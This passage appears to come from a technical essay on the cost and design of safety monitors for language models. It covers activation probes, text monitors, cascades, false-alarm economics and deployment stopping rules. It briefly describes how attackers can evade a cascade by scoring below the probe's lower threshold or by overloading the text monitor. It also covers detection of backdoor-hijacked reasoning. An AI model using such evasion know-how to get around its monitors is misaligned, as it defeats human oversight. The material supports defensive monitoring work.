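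A replayed probe can still make a service safer. In one test, a replayed probe blocked answers from a 14-billion-parameter model that had lost much of its safety training through later fine-tuning. The share of successful attacks fell from 50.0% to 4.2%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 10.8% to 12.4%. In a similar test on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, Qwen3Guard did as well as the probe against one jailbreak and better against the other. An operator who has to replay text anyway therefore has little reason to choose a probe.

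### Cascades

A cascade runs a probe on every request and a text monitor on only some of them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* uses two thresholds. The cascade clears a request if the probe's score is at or below the lower threshold and flags it if the score is at or above the upper one. The text monitor decides the cases in between. If a share d of requests falls in between, the average cost per request is

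probe cost + d × text-monitor cost,

and d is called the deferral rate.

On the Llama-shaped service, running an 8-billion-parameter text monitor on a million conversations of 2,000 tokens costs about $44 in compute at $2 per GPU-hour. At a deferral rate of 5.5%, the cost falls to about $2.40. If the text monitor is as large as the main model, the same rate cuts the cost from about $390 to $21. The saving matters more for agents, whose long conversations are expensive to reread. In the 72-message example, a text monitor called at 5.5% of the checks would read about 29,000 tokens instead of 525,600.

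But deferrals add up over a long task, as false alarms do. If 5.5% of checks lead to a deferral and the checks are independent, 98% of 72-message runs will go to the text monitor at least once. A cascade that uses little compute per message on average may therefore still delay almost every long task.

Kramár and colleagues tested a cascade that runs a probe and defers some prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. One version had a lower test error than Flash alone at roughly 1/50 of the inference cost. The probe costs almost nothing to run, so that version must have deferred about 2% of prompts. The version with the lowest error deferred 8%, which costs about a twelfth as much as running Flash on every prompt. Its error was lower than that of either the probe or Flash alone, but the error bars are wide, so the improvement is uncertain. The saving is much more certain because it follows from the deferral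 rate.

A cascade can be more accurate than its text monitor alone because its two stages make different mistakes. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues saw this in their two-stage system and suggest that the first stage removes many harmless prompts that the second would have wrongly flagged, but few harmful ones. They found that using a probe as the first stage could cut the cost of their largest classifier by more than a factor of ten without a significant loss of performance.

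Their compute estimates also explain why the simplest probe works best when little compute is available. Suppose the whole monitor may use 5% as much compute as the main model, and the second stage is as large as the main model. A moving-average probe uses 0.1%, which leaves enough to send 4.9% of inputs to the second stage. A probe that appends a question to the prompt uses 3%, which leaves enough for 2% of inputs. A retrained final layer uses 4.25%, which leaves enough for only 0.75%, so its better accuracy has to make up for far fewer second checks.

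Cunningham, Peng and colleagues use only a lower threshold, so every suspicious prompt gets a second check. This seems sensible where misuse is rare, because few requests would score above an upper threshold. Sending those to the text monitor too takes little compute, and the text monitor can correct a false alarm before the service refuses the user.

A deferral rate measured on a test set may not predict the rate in production well. Kramár and colleagues point out that harmful cybersecurity prompts closely resemble legitimate defensive work, so a service for security engineers would probably defer far more often than a general chatbot. An attacker could also send many borderline requests to overload the text monitor. The operator needs spare capacity for such peaks, or a rule for handling requests when the queue is full.

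Attackers can also concentrate on evading the probe. If a harmful request scores below the lower threshold, the cascade never passes it to the text monitor, however accurate that monitor is. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had not tested their cascades against people who tried this. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence.

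Google nevertheless uses probes to look for cyberattack misuse in public versions of Gemini. For Anthropic, the closest published evidence is the shadow test in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, where the probe escalated 5.5% of exchanges to a second stage and the refusal rate was 0.05%. If all those refusals came from the second stage, it cleared about 109 of every 110 exchanges it received. The probe alone, at the same threshold, would have refused about a hundred times as many requests.

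### Latency and hardware

The monitor that needs the fewest GPUs isn't always the fastest. The table gives the delay before a verdict on a finished 2,000-token conversation, calculated for H100 GPUs at 400 trillion FLOPs per second and 3.35 TB/s of memory bandwidth. It leaves out queueing and start-up time.

| Monitor | GPUs added | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the serving model | 0 | About a millisecond |
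| 8-billion-parameter text monitor, one-word verdict | 1 | 0.08 s |
| 70-billion-parameter text monitor, one-word verdict | 4 | 0.18 s |
| Probe at layer 31, after replay | 1 | 0.27 s |
| 8-billion-parameter text monitor, 200 tokens of reasoning | 1 | 1.0 s |
| 70-billion-parameter text monitor, 200 tokens of reasoning | 4 | 2.3 s |

The large text monitor that gives a one-word verdict needs four times as many GPUs as the small one that writes out its reasoning, but it finishes almost six times as fast. Writing the reasoning accounts for more than 90% of the small monitor's delay. An operator who must block answers should therefore shorten the monitor's output before switching to a smaller model.

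Some monitors run faster if the operator adds hardware. *Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for models that reason about images. It looks for reasoning that a hidden trigger in the image has redirected to an attacker's answer. After each sentence of the reasoning, the detector adds a cue that makes the model give its current answer, and records the probability of each option. It also scores the reasoning again with the image replaced by a black frame. A 25-sentence trace needs 26 answer readouts plus the second scoring. These are independent, so the operator can run them one after another on existing GPUs or all at once on additional ones.

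A cascade adds little delay on average but doesn't help the slowest requests. If the text monitor takes one second and the deferral rate is 5.5%, the average added delay is 55 ms. But the deferred requests wait the full second, and since they make up more than 1% of traffic, the 99th-percentile latency can rise by nearly as much as if the text monitor ran on every request.

### Customers who receive only text

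Many companies use a language model through an interface that accepts and returns text. They can't run an activation monitor on that model, however little it would cost, because the hidden states stay on the provider's servers. Only the provider, or a company that runs an open-weight model itself, can attach a probe.

Some interfaces also return the probabilities of likely tokens, which allow a limited form of internal monitoring. Zhang, Wei and colleagues' detector uses next-token probabilities instead of hidden states, and reached an average AUC of 0.993 on the kinds of question used in the attacks and 0.979 on others. But it requires probabilities over the full vocabulary and the ability to score altered inputs, so a short list of likely tokens would only approximate the method.

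A customer who receives only text can replay it through an open-weight model and run a probe there, but this requires a full forward pass and may miss information that only the original model's hidden states contain. The customer also can't replay any reasoning that the provider hides. *When Do Model Internals Help?* gives some idea of how much monitors lose without the reasoning. When monitors had to predict whether an answer would be harmful before it started, text monitors that saw only the prompt did no better than guessing. With access to the reasoning, the best replayed probe reached an AUC of 0.696 and the best text monitor 0.672.

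For most such customers, a text monitor is the practical choice. They can call it through an interface too, but this may limit how precisely they can set the threshold. Pramod and colleagues averaged five scores per check on the models they ran themselves, but with Claude Haiku 4.5 they got only a single whole-number score from 1 to 10. In the decomposition test, this monitor flagged about 14% of harmless conversations when a score of 9 or 10 triggered an alarm. Raising the threshold to 10 eliminated these false alarms, but the monitor then caught just 55% of the attacks. Averaging scores from several calls would give finer steps, but the customer would pay for every call.

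## Deciding whether to deploy a monitor

A monitor is worth deploying if the harm it prevents outweighs its total cost. For a large service, most of that cost usually comes from handling false alarms. The cost of computing rarely changes the decision unless the operator uses an expensive method to capture or store hidden states.

### The value of a monitor

The calculation starts with an operational unit, which is the request, conversation or agent task on which somebody pays for an alarm. The expected value of a monitor per unit is

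V = π R₁ (H − r) − (1 − π) R₀ K − M − F/N.

- π is the share of units that are harmful.
- R₁ is the share of harmful units on which the monitor raises an alarm, and R₀ is the share of harmless units on which it does.
- H is the harm that one true alarm averts, and r is the cost of handling that alarm.
- K is the cost of a false alarm. It includes the reviewer's time and, if the service refuses or delays an answer, the loss to the user.
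- M is the running cost per unit, including capture, scoring, storage and any second classifier.
- F is the cost of building or refitting the monitor, and N is the number of units it covers before the next refit.

Setting V to zero and solving for H gives the break-even harm per detected case:

H* = r + ((1 − π) R₀ K + M + F/N) / (π R₁).

Few operators can say exactly how much harm an attack would cause, but they can usually judge whether the harm exceeds H*. If misuse becomes ten times rarer and nothing else changes, each detection has to prevent about ten times as much harm to justify the monitor.

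Gao writes the objective as bR₁ − cR₀ − C, where C is the cost of monitoring and b and c are benefits and costs that the operator specifies. The value of b has to account for how rare harm is. If one request in 100,000 is harmful, an operator who sets b to the full harm of an attack overstates the benefit by a factor of 100,000.

The same equation, solved for R₀, gives the highest false-alarm rate at which a monitor is still worth using. *RESCUE* (2026) calculates this rate for monitors that stop and reset a robot when it seems to be failing. In one test, the monitor caught 88% of failures, but resetting was worthwhile only if the false-alarm rate stayed below 1.01%, and the actual rate was 7.25%. With a second robot-control model, the break-even rate was 0.45% and the actual rate 7.04%. In both cases, leaving the robot alone would have been better. Late alarms made resetting even less worthwhile,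 because a reset saves less time when the robot has already spent most of an attempt failing.

### Checks and tasks

If a monitor has a 5% false-alarm rate per check (p = 0.05) and makes ten independent checks per task (n = 10), the chance of at least one false alarm during a task is 1 − (1 − p)^n, or 40.1%. An operator who used the 5% rate in the formula for R₀ would underestimate the cost of false alarms per task by a factor of eight.

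Real checks are rarely independent, so Gao also gives bounds that don't assume independence. If the false alarms always occur together on the same tasks, the rate per task stays at 5%. If no two ever fall on the same task, it reaches 50%. Testing more single checks can't narrow this range, so the operator has to measure the false alarm rate on whole tasks. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) measures it on whole responses, counting a safe response as a false alarm if the score crosses the threshold at any step. For an agent that produces many responses or retries after a failure, the rate has to be measured over more than a single response.

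To keep the false-alarm rate at 5% per task over ten independent checks, a monitor needs a rate of about 0.5% per check. This requires a stricter threshold, which can make the monitor miss many more real cases. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), a probe on Qwen3-32B caught 31 of 38 calls in which an agent leaked information, while flagging 5.5% of calls in episodes where the agent refused to leak. With a threshold set for whole episodes, it caught only 10 of 38 leaking episodes. If each flag sends one call to a reviewer, the operator can estimate the workload from the rate per call, but if a flag halts the agent, the rate per episode matters because one false alarm interrupts the whole task.

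### Why a high AUC is not enough

AUC is the chance that a monitor ranks a random harmful example above a random harmless one. It averages over all thresholds, but an operator uses only one. Suppose 8% of harmless examples score higher than every harmful example, and the other 92% score lower. The AUC is 0.92, but any threshold that limits false alarms to 5% misses every harmful example.

Gao found a similar result in AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections. The monitors read the hidden states of an agent, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, after it received an injected instruction, and predicted whether it would carry out the instruction. The agent attempted each case ten times. One monitor, which averaged the hidden states over the request, had an AUC of 0.92 on individual attempts. With the false-alarm rate per case limited to 5%, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the attack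 succeeded on at least one attempt. With a 10% limit, it detected four.

Three other monitors in the same test failed in a different way, by raising too many false alarms. One used the last token's hidden state, one used only information visible in the text, and one combined the two. Gao set their thresholds to keep false alarms below 10%, but the monitors flagged 18.7–20.0% of harmless cases. If the test cases had resembled the calibration cases, the hidden-state monitor would have had about a 0.2% chance of raising so many false alarms. The likely cause is therefore a difference between the two sets of cases. A similar difference could arise when an operator moves from test data to real traffic.

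The test is small and deliberately demanding. Gao decided in advance to require at least 40 positive cases and labels the result as having insufficient support. Counting ten attempts as one unit also makes false alarms harder to avoid. At the 5% limit, the text-based monitor detected 5 of 14 positive cases with one attempt per case and 2 of 38 with ten. The results therefore don't predict how a monitor would perform on an agent that tries each task once.

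Hidden states helped considerably on two other datasets. Adding them to a monitor based on word patterns raised detection of high-stakes conversations from 38% to 64% at the 5% limit. When the task was to predict whether a model would refuse a request, detection rose from 61% to 72%.

Operators should compare monitors at the false-alarm rate they can accept. In an exploratory test, Gao trained a refusal monitor to perform well at false-alarm rates up to 10%. Its AUC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, so an operator choosing by AUC would have rejected it. But at the 10% limit, it detected more refusals (81.1% instead of 77.8%) and raised fewer false alarms (6.7% instead of 8.7%).

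Some users can also get far more false alarms than the average rate suggests. In AgentDojo, the text-based monitor's false-alarm rate at the 5% limit was 2.7% overall but 14.3% on tasks involving Slack, a workplace chat program.

### A worked decision

In an example with invented numbers, a service handles ten million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. A probe flags 1% of all requests, including 80 of the harmful ones. A text monitor checks the flagged requests and sends 5% of them, including 72 of the harmful ones, to a human reviewer. Each review takes five minutes and costs $2, at $24 an hour.

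To estimate costs, we assume that the service runs the Llama-shaped model on 2,000 tokens per request, at $2 per GPU-hour. The model alone then costs about $3,900 a day. We also assume that the probe reduces throughput by 1%, the text monitor has 8 billion parameters, and a refit is done every 90 days for $10,000.

| Item | Calculation | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | 5,000 alarms × $2 | $10,000 |
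| Probe | 1% more GPU capacity | $39 |
| Text monitor | 100,000 conversations | $4 |
| Refitting | $10,000 / 90 | $111 |

Human review costs about 230 times as much as the monitor's compute and more than twice as much as running the main model. It would take 52 people working eight hours a day. The total cost is $141 per detected case, which is the break-even harm H*. That is a low price for stopping someone from getting help with a biological weapon, but probably too high for stopping a spam email.

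The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the number of detected cases at 72 unless the change affects it.

| Change | Review per day | Computing per day | Break-even harm per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10,000 | $44 | $141 |
| Computing costs ten times as much | $10,000 | $436 | $146 |
| Only 0.5% of flags survive the second check | $1,000 | $44 | $16 |
| No second check (80 cases detected) | $200,000 | $39 | $2,500 |
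| Half as many cases detected | $10,000 | $44 | $282 |
| Ten harmful requests a day instead of 100 | $10,000 | $44 | $1,410 |
| Specialists review at $20 each | $100,000 | $44 | $1,390 |

The result depends on how many alarms reach a person, how much each one costs to review, and how rare harm is. The cost of computing hardly affects it. Even if a second check were perfect and passed on only the 72 real cases, reviewing them would cost $144, more than three times the computing bill.

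A probe's low computing cost can therefore be a poor reason to choose it over a text monitor. Running the 8-billion-parameter text monitor on every request would cost about $440 a day, $400 more than the cascade. It would make up that difference if it sent reviewers 200 fewer alarms a day, a reduction of 4%.

Compute costs matter if the operator builds the monitor badly. If a Python hook cut throughput by 60%, replacing the lost capacity would cost about $5,800 a day. Storing one layer's hidden states for 30 days would cost about $7,900 a day. For a small service, the fixed cost of refitting matters most. At 10,000 requests a day and the same rates, review would cost $10 a day and refitting $111, so the break-even harm would rise to about $1,700.

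More false alarms can lower R₁ as well as raise the review bill. The reviewers in the example read about 68 harmless conversations for every harmful one, and they may start to approve alarms without looking closely. *ScopeJudge* (2026), a study of monitors for AI agents that test computer security, warns of this "approval fatigue".

Software can help reviewers decide which alarms to read first. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) ranks alarms by how likely they are to be false. When reviewers could check only 5% of alarms, its ranking found a third more false alarms than an existing method. Training took 163 seconds on one GPU, or about nine cents at the price above. The method doesn't change the monitor's decisions, so it doesn't shorten the review queue by itself. It could help a service that blocks requests automatically find the users it has wrongly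 blocked.

### Error weights as judgements

Researchers often weight the different kinds of error instead of putting a price on harm. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* chooses thresholds that minimise a weighted average of error rates. False alarms on ordinary traffic get a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions 2. The researchers chose these weights because attacks are very rare and because they want to almost never flag ordinary users, but can accept occasional false alarms on cybersecurity questions.

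These weights imply a price. In the formula for V, the weight of a false alarm relative to a miss is

(1 − π) K / (π (H − r)).

For ordinary traffic, the paper sets this ratio to 50/5, or 10. If one request in 100,000 is an attack, catching an attack must be worth about 10,000 times the cost of a false alarm. With $2 false alarms, that is $20,000 per attack. If one request in 1,000 is an attack, the same weights imply only about $200. An operator who copies the weights without having similar traffic therefore adopts a different judgement about harm. (The calculation compares one test set of each kind, whereas the paper averages over several.)

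The choice of weights can determine which monitor looks better. With the weights above, the researchers' selected probe had an error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a text monitor. When missed attacks had a weight of 1 instead of 5, the probe's error was 0.88% and Flash's was 1.32%. The researchers used the lower weight first, but abandoned it because it led to a great many missed attacks. With that weight, the probe missed 70% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, compared with 42% with the final weights.

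*ScopeJudge* recommends two settings rather than a single weighting. One detects most violations at low cost, and the other detects as many as possible before false alarms become overwhelming. The operator, who knows more about the harm at stake, chooses between them.

### Hard limits

Some requirements can rule out a design regardless of its expected value. A voice service that has to start answering within 200 ms can't wait a second for a text monitor to generate its reasoning. If 99% of requests must meet that limit, the service also can't use a cascade that sends 5.5% of them to such a monitor.

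A ban on retaining content rules out storing hidden states and replaying text. It may also rule out human review, since a reviewer needs something to read. If it does, the monitor has to act automatically, and K becomes the cost of wrongly refusing a user instead of a reviewer's time.

Review capacity is another limit. Pramod and colleagues point out that when misuse is rare, nearly all flagged traffic is harmless, so the number of available reviewers in effect sets the false-alarm rate. Twenty reviewers who each read 96 alarms a day can handle 1,920. In the worked example, the operator would have to raise the thresholds enough to cut alarms by 62%, and accept missing more misuse.

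Hard limits are also partly a matter of judgement. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) presented the text monitors in *Constitutional Classifiers* as practical to deploy. The monitors increased inference computing by 23.7% and refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or 38,000 extra refusals a day for a service handling ten million daily requests. A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues wrote that these increases had "limited the deployment viability" of the system.

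The Gemini researchers also tried strict cutoffs for false-alarm rates when they compared probes, but dropped them because tiny changes could push a probe over the limit and make the results confusing. Cutoffs are still appropriate for absolute requirements, such as those in a contract, but a penalty in the formula is better for a softer preference.

### Should probes run by default?

The case for running probes by default is that they require little extra computation. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues describe this as "virtually no additional computational cost", and McKenzie and colleagues count on a second monitor to check most of a probe's false alarms. On this view, even a mediocre probe is worth having, because a better monitor can discard its false alarms with little extra work. Neither paper says that every operator should deploy a probe.

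Gao starts from the opposite position, that a good probe result doesn't establish a valid alarm. An operator also has to show that the threshold holds on new data, that the monitor detects enough harm at that threshold, and that it adds to what a text-based monitor could detect at the same moment. None of Gao's four tests met the full standard. Pramod and colleagues similarly warn against treating high AUCs as evidence that their text monitors are ready to block real traffic.

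*Probing is not enough*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and argues that a probe needs evidence of its value, including evidence that the direction it reads causes the behaviour. The post cites a probe that detected whether a model knew it was being tested, with an AUC of about 0.83, but steering the model along the same direction recovered less than 5% of the behaviour.

The causal test seems too strict for a monitor. A probe can detect misuse through a signal that accompanies it without causing it, as a fire alarm detects fire through smoke. That correlation may fail when the traffic changes or an attacker learns to avoid the signal, but tests on new traffic and against attackers check for that more directly than the causal test does.

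Separating scoring from acting resolves much of the remaining disagreement. In the worked example, running the probe without acting on its scores costs about $150 a day, including refits. That can be worth paying to learn how often the probe would raise alarms, provided the service is allowed to keep the scores, but it doesn't prevent any harm. Once alarms lead to reviews or refusals, the operator must count the cost of false alarms again and needs Gao's evidence. Scoring without acting is a reasonable default for a large service that already has a reliable way to capture hidden states. For a small service, the refits alone may be too expensive.

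### From constraints to a stopping rule

The operator first lists the latency limits, retention rules and review capacity, and checks whether the serving engine gives access to hidden states. The operator also chooses the operational unit and the action that follows an alarm, because both determine which false-alarm rate matters.

**2. Choosing the cheapest adequate design**

A one-layer linear probe inside the execution graph, followed by a text monitor, is a good starting point for a service that runs its own model. The operator should compare designs by total cost, including review. At $2 per review, a change that adds $100 a day in computing is worthwhile if it removes more than 50 alarms a day without losing detections. The operator should also test a text monitor alone at the same false-alarm rate.

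The operator tests the monitor in stages, first offline and then in shadow mode on live traffic. The operator then lets the monitor act on a small share of traffic, starting with human review or another action that is easy to reverse.

False alarms are much easier to find in live traffic than misses. In the worked example, the monitor misses 28 harmful requests a day among almost ten million. Reading 10,000 random unflagged conversations would cost $20,000 and would probably find none of them. Estimating R₁ therefore requires testing with known harmful prompts and with people who try to evade the monitor. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues used over 1,700 hours of such testing. At $100 an hour, that would cost $170,000, as much as 17 days of review in the example.

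**4. The operator can set a stopping rule before the trial.** Suppose each caught case is worth $500 to the operator and each alarm costs $2 to review. Review is then worthwhile only if at least 0.4% of alarms are real. If exactly 0.4% were real, the chance of finding no real case among 750 alarms would be 0.996⁷⁵⁰, or about 5%, so the operator could plan to stop if the first 750 contain none. Reviewing those alarms would cost $1,500. With 1% of traffic in the trial, the monitor produces 50 alarms a day, so the test would take 15 days.

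An operator who checks a fixed-size test like this one every day and stops at the first bad result is more likely to make a wrong decision, because each check adds another chance of error. Continuous monitoring therefore needs a rule designed for repeated checks. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) studies such rules for an operator who sees every input for free but pays to learn whether the outcome was bad. The rules limit the chance of a false alarm within any fixed period while keeping the number of paid labels within a budget. The budget applies only while the system is safe, and according to the paper, labelling can cost much more after a real change.

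After launch, the operator should repeat the calculation whenever the model, the traffic or the action changes. If the new break-even harm exceeds what a caught case is worth, the operator should return the monitor to shadow mode until a better threshold or second check lowers the cost.
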